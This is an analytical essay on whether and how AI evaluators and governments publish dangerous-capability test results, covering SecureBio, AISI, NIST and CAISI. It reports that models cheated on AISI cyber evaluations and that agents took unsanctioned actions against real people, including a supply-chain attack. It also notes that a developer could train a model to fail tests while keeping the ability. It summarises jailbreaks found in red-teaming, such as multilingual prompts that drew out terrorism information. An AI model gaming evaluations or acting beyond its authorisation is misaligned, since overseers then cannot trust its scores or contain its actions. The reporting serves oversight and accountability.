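Hazard cannot explain many of the other omissions. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from SecureBio, a research organisation that works to prevent pandemics. For this test, the Gemini report gave margins of error but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no margins of error. Neither margins of error nor human scores would help anyone make a weapon. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini's six results, they found that the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format.

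The format of a test can also affect what readers conclude from it. OpenAI had o3 pick a single correct answer to each virology question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had failed to detect a real improvement, and a sentence about that format's limits would have warned readers without revealing any biology.

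### The Virology Capabilities Test and its terms

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built VCT. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question presented an experiment and asked what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then discarded any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 included an image. It also left out material it judged too hazardous.

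Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key in a few cases, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer reliable. Outsiders who don't have the questions cannot help settle whether the models or the answer key are right.

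SecureBio has published the rules it follows in all its model assessments. It sorts its tests into those it keeps private, those it shares with collaborators and those it makes public, and it has undertaken to disclose which is which. The main terms are:

- It keeps some questions, called a holdout set, away from everyone outside the organisation.
- When it runs a private test for a developer, it does not hand over the answers or other scoring information.
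- It reports only overall scores, so a developer cannot work on particular questions.
- Developers may not train their models on any part of a test.
- It plants canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked text easy to trace, and looks for questions that have become public.

The holdout set lets SecureBio check for contamination without relying on a developer's promise. Suppose the evaluator in the invented test had shared 150 questions and held back 50 of equal difficulty. If the model scored 68% on the shared questions and 44% on the held-back ones, its overall score would still be 62%, but the gap would be strong evidence that the model had seen the shared questions. Outsiders still have to trust the evaluator to make this comparison and report it honestly.

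Readers may also struggle to tell which version of a test a developer used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model tested in November 2026, gives results for the text-only part of VCT and lists 279 questions in the full test, 172 of them with images. That leaves 107 text-only questions, whereas SecureBio counted 101 in a larger test of 322. SecureBio may have revised the test, or someone may have counted differently. Without a list of questions, readers cannot tell whether scores on the two versions are comparable.

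A public assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how the rules work in practice. SecureBio had access to unreleased versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and any human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also reported scores on three tests that *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists as non-public: 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on work with especially dangerous pathogens and 53.2% on very rare expert knowledge.

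The report gives enough detail for some useful checks. It gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points for the VCT score after at least ten runs, which can only reflect variation between runs. A different set of 322 questions could easily have moved the score by two or three points, so small leads over other models deserve little weight. The report also gives the share of questions the model refused, which matters because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. On a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

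SecureBio found that some of the model's refusals still contained the help requested. It quoted an answer in which the model declined a request and then named suitable tools. Placeholders replace the purpose of the request and the names of the tools. Readers lose almost nothing from the redaction, because the finding is about the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on the biological details.

SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to publish by using its own list of topics that AI models should refuse to discuss, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. It has also promised to say whether a redaction affects its conclusions. This is better than leaving gaps unexplained, but SecureBio has business ties to the companies it assesses. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several leading AI developers and has supplied them with data for filtering dangerous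 topics out of training. SecureBio says that no payment depends on the results and that its public reports disclose any funding. Readers still have to trust SecureBio on the quality of the hidden questions, even though it sells access to them.

### Secret tests and leaked tests

Critics of secret tests object that outsiders can't audit them. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers often publish results from tests they built themselves and barely documented. They compare the risk to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests to supply false evidence about its own cars. An error in a hidden answer key can also survive for years, because the people most likely to notice it never see the questions.

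Evaluators reply that a published test soon stops working. Developers train their models on nearly all the text they can collect, so questions posted online are likely to end up in the training data along with their answers. A model can then score well from memory and look more dangerous than it is. Leaks can also hide danger, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse or fail those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

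The reply justifies less secrecy than evaluators sometimes claim. It doesn't justify hiding the number of questions, the experts' scores or how graders worked. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries far less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test. The argument also stops applying once an evaluator retires a test, because leaked answers can no longer spoil it. After that, only hazardous questions need protection. VCT's creators removed the most hazardous material and describe the remaining techniques as standard methods in daily use, so contamination is a large part of the case for guarding its questions. That makes VCT a better candidate for eventual release than a test about weapons, although a collection of expert solutions to virology problems could still help a malicious reader.

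Before then, an evaluator can meet much of the demand for an audit by letting an independent virologist read a random sample of the questions and publish an opinion on them. Cryptographic methods can add a narrower assurance, for example that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

### Managed access to biological data

Some studies produce data that other scientists need in full. Managed access means giving such data only to vetted applicants, on stated terms. A prominent case involves companies that make DNA to order and screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a dangerous protein. A Microsoft-led study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI could redesign such proteins so that the screening software missed them. The software did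 not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on patches that greatly improved detection.

The public paper describes the weakness, the remedy and the general method. The sensitive data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that decides who may have it. This division fits what Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about attackers and defenders. A fix existed and a few companies could install it, so publishing the main finding put pressure on any that had not installed it. The data would still have helped someone look for gaps in the patched software.

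Managed access lets a qualified sceptic repeat the analysis, which a summary does not allow, but it also gives the gatekeeper power over who may criticise the work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, lists IBBIS, Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers as affiliations. Having the manufacturers on the team made it easier to fix the problem. But IBBIS, which took part in the research, also controls the data that a critic would need. An outside panel to hear appeals from rejected applicants would make the arrangement more credible.

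Others want to extend the approach beyond single studies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes stricter access for riskier tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and procedures for verifying them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs the framework with a policy paper in *Science* about the data used to train such tools. Some developers have voluntarily left virology data out of training, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but anyone can train a downloadable model on that data while it remains online. Pannu, one of the policy paper's authors, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

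Restrictions can do little about existing copies of public data, so they work best for new data. They also depend on agreement about what is dangerous. Axios reported in February 2026 that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses a meaningful risk, which left some to decide for themselves.

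## Review before publication in government institutes

A private evaluator such as SecureBio decides for itself what to release, but a government researcher's draft has to satisfy people outside the research team, some of whom may worry more about its consequences than its accuracy. The draft can go through a technical review, a security review, a check by the tested company for confidential material, the press office, and finally a minister or agency head. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published rules for most of these steps. AISI has described the technical review and part of the security review, but outsiders have to infer the rest.

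### The checks at AISI

AISI does much of its reviewing before a test begins, because a developer may hand over a model shortly before launch. According to *Early lessons*, staff write an experiment plan and a draft report and get both approved before they start work on the model. The draft covers the threat, the tasks, the scoring and the headline claims the results might support. Research directors and outside advisers comment on it. AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice of committing to a method before seeing the data. Staff can finalise the prompts and settings only once they have the model.

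Agreeing on the form of the claims in advance should make it harder to soften an unwelcome result, because comparing the final text with the draft would reveal the change. But *Early lessons* contains no promise to publish these drafts, so only insiders could make that comparison.

The security rules cover how staff handle information more than how they clear a report. AISI follows the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive material and adds its own. It also aims to give developers its results before they launch a model, but in October 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might affect national security. Some findings may therefore be too sensitive to share freely even with the company that built the model.

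The remaining steps are inferences. A developer that sees the results early, and has given AISI confidential information, very probably gets a chance to point out confidential material before publication. *Early lessons* does not describe such a check, or what happens if the company asks for other changes. It also does not mention a press office or a minister. Civil servants ordinarily consult both about sensitive announcements, and a warning about a named company's product would surely be sensitive, so AISI probably consults them too. This is a guess based on usual practice, and it is not evidence that a minister has ever changed or stopped an AISI report.

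### What AISI has released

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. According to AISI, they covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their performance as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. The institute later said the results covered four models, all from major companies, which the report identified only by colours. A business using one of these models could not tell whether a reported weakness affected it, and outsiders could not check later whether the developer had fixed the problem.

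Using colours instead of real names mainly protected the companies. Real names might have pointed attackers to the easiest target, but that hazard is a weak explanation for withholding them.

Six months later, AISI began naming the models it tested. In November and December 2024 it reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which it had tested before release with its American counterpart. In November 2025 it described alignment tests, which look for behaviour a model's developers did not intend, on three named Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

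The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of evaluations to describe the overall direction of AI development. This is useful to a minister who wants to know how fast capabilities are growing. It is much less useful for deciding whether one company's safeguards are good enough, because a trend across many models can hide a bad result for any one of them.

AISI's 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview were far more specific, and they let outsiders follow the progress of a model that most of them could not use. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April without putting it on general release. Within two weeks, AISI published its cyber results, naming the model and giving the number of attempts and the average number of steps completed. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes a second set of results, from May,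 for a newer version. This version completed the simulated company network in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

Those figures are all about cyberattacks. In its 2026 posts, AISI announces cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but no comparable evaluation of a named model's chemical or biological abilities. Its research agenda also leaves out this field. The obvious reason is that publishing such findings could be hazardous, but AISI could still publish an overall score, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5. AISI may have other reasons, such as the wishes of the security agencies it works with, but it has not given them in the agenda.

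AISI has published some findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Later that summer it disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why one of the agents, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The report on cheating is better evidence of candour than the disclosure about the agents, because outsiders were unlikely to discover the cheating. The people affected by the agents might have made that incident public anyway.

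### Elections and the move to the Cabinet Office

British civil servants limit their announcements in the weeks before a general election. AISI's list of posts has no entries between 20 May and 23 August 2024, and the election was on 4 July. The pre-election rules may explain the first part of this gap, but they cannot account for the seven weeks after the vote, when a new government was settling in.

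A larger change came in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, AISI's parent department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A second announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, said it would join a new office there alongside an AI Taskforce responsible for promoting growth and the use of AI in public services. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and leads the taskforce, whose chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

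The move makes it easier for AISI to reach the people who can act on its warnings. It also makes it easier for those people to influence AISI, and they are now publicly committed to spreading the technology it tests. Neither announcement guarantees that AISI may publish its findings.

AISI has shown no sign so far of pulling back from publishing. In late July it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI, after CAISI was reportedly ordered to pause its own public reports. In late September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and it later published its report on the Zero Energy network. But this record covers only a few months, and it would not include any report that officials had stopped.

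### Routine review at NIST

NIST's scientists cannot send a manuscript to a publisher until the institute's Editorial Review Board has approved it. NIST says five people typically read each paper: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the board. The board's chair makes a quick final check. The readers look for unsupported conclusions, unclear figures and missing estimates of uncertainty.

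They also apply a policy on commercial products that matters for AI. NIST evaluates such products only under a formal agreement, and authors are supposed to use generic terms instead of product names where possible. A NIST paper might therefore refer to "Application A" even if nobody had raised a hazard and no company had asked for secrecy.

The Department of Commerce order *Public Communications* (2008) limits officials' control over what scientists publish, and protects fundamental research most strongly. The head of the agency or a delegate must approve written material on such research, but may not refuse because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. Press officers may help with style and presentation but may not alter the substance. An employee whose paper is turned down can demand the reason within two business days. The employee has 45 days from the refusal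 to appeal, and should receive a ruling within two business days of filing.

AI evaluations could easily fall outside these protections. A paper does not count as fundamental research if it contains proprietary, classified or legally restricted information, or if it also discusses policy, budgets or management. A paper on tests of a non-public model could be excluded for the first reason, and a critique of a government standard for the second. An excluded paper is an "official communication". Press officers still cannot rewrite its science, but the ban on refusing approval for policy reasons no longer applies. The author's immediate supervisor decides a paper's category, though the author can appeal that decision too.

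| Step | AISI | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | documented; much of it takes place before the test | documented; five readers and the board's chair |
| Security review | partly documented; rules for handling information | partly documented; restricted material loses the protection for research |
| Check by the tested company | inferred | inferred |
| Press office | inferred | documented; helps with research papers and must approve official statements to the media |
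| Minister or agency head | inferred | documented; agency head or a delegate must approve |

NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) also requires the agency to ensure that nobody suppresses or alters findings for political purposes. The agency's clearance procedures must expressly forbid censorship and unreasonable delay, and the policy covers political appointees as well as scientists. NIST has since revised its publication review. In *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*, Fung, Hall and colleagues (2025) designed a survey to find out what staff thought of the changes.

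The wider Department of Commerce's policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), has been in force since August 2026. It prohibits violations of scientific integrity, which it defines in terms of honesty, objectivity and transparency, but it has no equally explicit ban on political suppression. Agencies may keep their own policies that do not conflict with it. If an agency has no procedure for complaints, an officer designated by the commerce secretary decides whether a complaint deserves an investigation and chooses the five employees who carry it out. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary go to the department's inspector general instead.

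### The unpublished red-teaming report of 2024

The 2008 order and NIST's ban on political suppression were both in force in January 2025, when a finished report on weaknesses in AI systems was not published. The report resulted from an exercise run by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, in connection with NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

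Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the red-teaming exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. An online qualifying round, open to any adult living in the United States, enrolled 457 people in autumn 2024. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers, divided them into two teams, and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, on 24–26 October. Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The teams tried to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for this kind of testing.

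The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells an August 2025 WIRED story. They tested Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, an avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The testers also found some categories in AI 600-1 too vague to use.

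A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote a report on the weaknesses and that it was never published. The post notes that this was January 2025 and leaves readers to infer why. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government's interest had shifted to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

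Biden was still president until 20 January, so if WIRED's sources are right, officials may have shelved the report in anticipation of what their next superiors would want, without anyone ordering them to. Integrity rules handle this poorly because a manager who never schedules a release has not formally refused anything, so an author has no decision to appeal. The 2008 order also gives the right of appeal only to employees, and the testers had come in through a public competition.

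The risk of misuse and company confidentiality could each partly explain why NIST did not publish the report. Some of the 139 methods would have helped people misuse the systems, including downloaded copies of Llama that Meta could no longer fix. But NIST could have removed the working methods and kept the number of successes in each category and the criticism of AI 600-1. The companies had volunteered and sent representatives to the event, and NIST could have protected their confidentiality by replacing their names with letters.

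NIST took roughly that approach with the wider ARIA pilot, which included the qualifying round. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers tried to make the applications reveal the endings of television series, suggest meals that broke a user's diet, or give false travel information. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, so NIST could describe the attacks without helping anyone do harm. NIST (2025) printed the testers' instructions and questionnaires and gave example scores for applications labelled A, B and C. In 49 of one set of 267 judgements (18%), reviewers found that an application had broken its rules.

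That report came out in November 2025, so NIST could publish red-teaming results under the Trump administration. This suggests that red-teaming itself was not off limits, but the unpublished exercise carried different political risks. It tested for disinformation, among other things, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing the term "misinformation" from NIST's framework. The plan also called for similar red-teaming, so officials may have misjudged what the new administration would object to.

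Politics is the best-supported explanation for the missing report, though the evidence is mainly unnamed sources and a participant's hint. NIST's internal records could probably settle the matter by showing whether anyone submitted the report for clearance and, if so, who stopped it. Kennedy and colleagues published their account a year after the exercise. They did not list the 139 methods and referred to the agency behind the conference event only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

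## Classified testing and the halt to published evaluations in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified system for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Classified test results are secret from the start, unlike the papers that NIST reviews for publication, and officials decide afterwards whether to release any part of them. A week after the order, newspapers reported that officials had told CAISI, the government's main civilian testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations.

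### How a classified evaluation works

To grade a model's answer, a tester needs to know the right one. SecureBio could recruit virologists to write its questions because their knowledge comes from ordinary laboratories. But US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as "restricted data", which only cleared people may see, so only they can judge whether a model has got the design right. Their verdict is also sensitive, because many claims about bomb design circulate in public, some of them false, and a list of the answers a model got right would confirm the true ones. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard.

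Other knowledge about threats is secret because of how a government obtained it. In the imagined cyberattack test, an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group keeps failing at one step, and publishing this would warn the group that somebody is watching. Agencies may also know of unpatched software flaws. Tests built on these flaws are useful because the flaws cannot have appeared in the model's training data, but anyone who saw the tests would learn the flaws.

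Testers need security clearances and a work-related reason to see the classified material. They also need the model on an approved computer system, since a classified question typed into a company's ordinary service would leave the government's control. The developer therefore has to install a copy of the model in a classified environment or give cleared staff a protected connection to the model. Most academics and nonprofit evaluators cannot meet these conditions, so they cannot run or repeat the tests.

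No agency appears to have explained publicly how it reduces a classified AI result to an unclassified summary. In ordinary US practice, authors mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level of secrecy, and an official with authority over the information removes or rewrites the restricted passages. The imagined test might then exist in three versions:

- Classified report: the model succeeded in seven tries out of ten at the step where a particular group keeps failing.
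- Version for the developer's cleared staff: the model gives real help at this step, with no mention of the group.
- Unclassified summary: the model gives attackers real help inside office networks.

Readers of the summary cannot tell whether it is based on ten tries or a thousand. The official could have left the score in without exposing the intelligence about the group, so a vague summary may reflect caution, habit or a wish to avoid questions.

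### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, divided this work among agencies. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the ability to act on their own. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risks. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, adds that the memorandum gave specialised roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, for cyber threats, and to the Department of Homeland Security for chemical and biological threats.

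The Energy Department had 120 days to start building a system to quickly test models for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The system had to run both classified and unclassified tests, and the classified ones could use restricted data and intelligence about threats.

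For biology, the memorandum asked several agencies for a plan for classified evaluations within 210 days. The Center for Health Security (2024) notes that the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and a government project that asks an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous could look like a violation. Secrecy makes that suspicion harder to dispel. Both deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025.

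The memorandum also had a classified annex on further security matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a White House official, Maher Bitar, had announced four months earlier that part of the document would stay classified. Readers knew from the public text that the annex existed and roughly what it covered. Congress still attaches classified annexes to public reports. A joint report on Chinese AI models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released on 20 November lists one in its table of contents, after two public annexes.

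Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the new memorandum as an effort to speed up the use of AI in national security and criticizes it for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights.

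### Forty evaluations, mostly unpublished

CAISI was meanwhile preparing to do more of its own testing in classified settings. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can join the evaluations. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", which allows for such tests but does not show that any had taken place. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments.

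The announcement put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40 but did not include how many CAISI had published. At least four were public before June 2026: the joint tests with AISI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Even if CAISI had published eight, four in five would be unpublished. The unpublished share could be larger still, because NIST was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers. DeepSeek is not known to have such an agreement, so the reports on its models may not be among the 40.

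CAISI thus seems to have published little about named American models even before anyone told it to stop. Some of its unpublished evaluations covered then-unreleased models, and commercial confidentiality is a likely reason for withholding those.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

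The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, and readers disagree about its meaning. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean that the director decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also connects the director's decision with the threshold, and notes that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. This second reading fits the wording better, because the threshold is the only thing the preceding sentence tells anyone to "determine". If it is right, the order leaves decisions about sharing to the agencies together. On either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to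 share anything with the public.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to covered models, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. This access would be for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. That could be well before the public gets the model, although news reports usually describe the period as up to 30 days before release. Another clause rules out compulsory licences for new models.

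Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers that stay out of the framework still cannot opt out of the benchmarking, because the NSA may assess any model. In practice, though, a developer that declines to cooperate could probably keep an unreleased model away from the NSA until launch.

The secrecy that followed the order went further than the order itself. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not classify tests for biological or chemical risks. It neither mentions CAISI nor forbids it to publish, and it mentions NIST only as the office through which the commerce secretary is to be consulted.

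### The reported order to stop publishing

The halt became public on 9 June, when the Wall Street Journal reported it, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause was to last while the government carried out the executive order. The officials who gave the instruction, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results inside the government. That same week Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, which gave many more people a reason to want an independent assessment.

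A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, gives a similar account but also relies on another outlet's unnamed sources, so it does not independently confirm the story. The instruction has not been made public, and it is unclear whether anyone wrote it down, which models it covered or what would end it.

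The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rivalry between offices could therefore have contributed to the halt, as well as security concerns.

In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted much of the security argument, including the risk that adversaries might steal American technology, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and argued that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. NIST's 2025 report on DeepSeek includes a finding of this kind. DeepSeek's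 most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

### Reports on Chinese models after the halt

Reports on Chinese models continued after the halt, at least at first. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The full version, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), carries the earlier date but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, which means someone edited it on the day of release.

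CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February. To show this, it also published scores for three named American models. The table gives the cyber results in per cent. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. CTF-Archive measures how many of 285 hacking puzzles the model solves.

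| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results measure the kind of dangerous capability that the halt was supposed to keep private. Either the instruction covered only reports devoted to American models, or officials made an exception.

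Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, so readers could not tell whose model was the most dangerous. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the U.S. models averaged 76.2% on the main test, ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. No American model in the GLM-5.2 report had scored above 57.2% on the same test. The two sets of results may not be perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4% to 24%, but the unnamed group probably included at least one model stronger than Mythos Preview.

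The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and CAISI does not appear to have published another evaluation by early December. On 24 November the centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed GLM-5.2 as the only evaluation in its news. The exception for Chinese models may therefore have ended too. But the centre is also small and has lost staff and two directors since April, which could explain the gap. According to its website, it still leads "unclassified evaluations", but the government has no general duty to publish a result just because it is unclassified.

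Reporting only on foreign models is politically convenient because it advertises American products, but CAISI also published findings in a foreign model's favor. It found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other downloadable models did, and that its safeguards against malicious cyber requests were fairly good in some tests. Buyers had no equally detailed report on the American alternatives.

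### The unclassified framework and the lawsuit

The distinction between unclassified and public information came up again on 3 August, when an unnamed White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios reported that the benchmarking and the threshold were classified but that the order did not classify the framework. The official answered that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

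A day later, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said the administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to companies that took part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that others might have to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

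Some of those terms could be commercially valuable. A "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model can look for flaws in its own software weeks before its competitors can, and a developer that knows how the government will treat a model can plan its launch accordingly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies covered or the trusted partners.

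Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with the allegation that the framework could hide corruption and manipulation of AI systems. This is a suspicion about what secrecy allows, and no evidence of such misuse has emerged. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

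The two sides also reached an agreement in September, but it did not lead to the release of the main documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, online by 2 November, describes a letter in which the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release them. The letter is better evidence than the anonymous briefings of August because it is a written refusal from a named office. Cairncross, who reportedly helped to stop CAISI's reports, leads that office and so is also responsible for withholding the framework.

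A federal judge can inspect withheld records in private and order their release. This could make the framework public, but probably not the benchmark, because the law exempts properly classified information from disclosure.

The evidence for each kind of secrecy differs:

| What the public cannot see | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's benchmarking process | classified | text of the executive order |
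| The threshold for a covered model | reportedly classified | Axios; the order's wording is less clear |
| The voluntary framework | unclassified but withheld | unnamed officials in August, then a written refusal |
| CAISI's evaluations of American models | withheld; some may be classified | unnamed sources, and the absence of new reports |

### The security case and the objections

The argument for classified testing has become stronger as models have improved. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network. By July, the best American models averaged 28.5. They could also run code of their choice, the most serious result on ExploitBench, in 20 of its 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 could do so in none. Ordinary tests soon become too easy for such models, and harder ones may have to use unpatched flaws or the NSA's own methods. Publishing those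 tests would help attackers and let developers train on the questions. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it.

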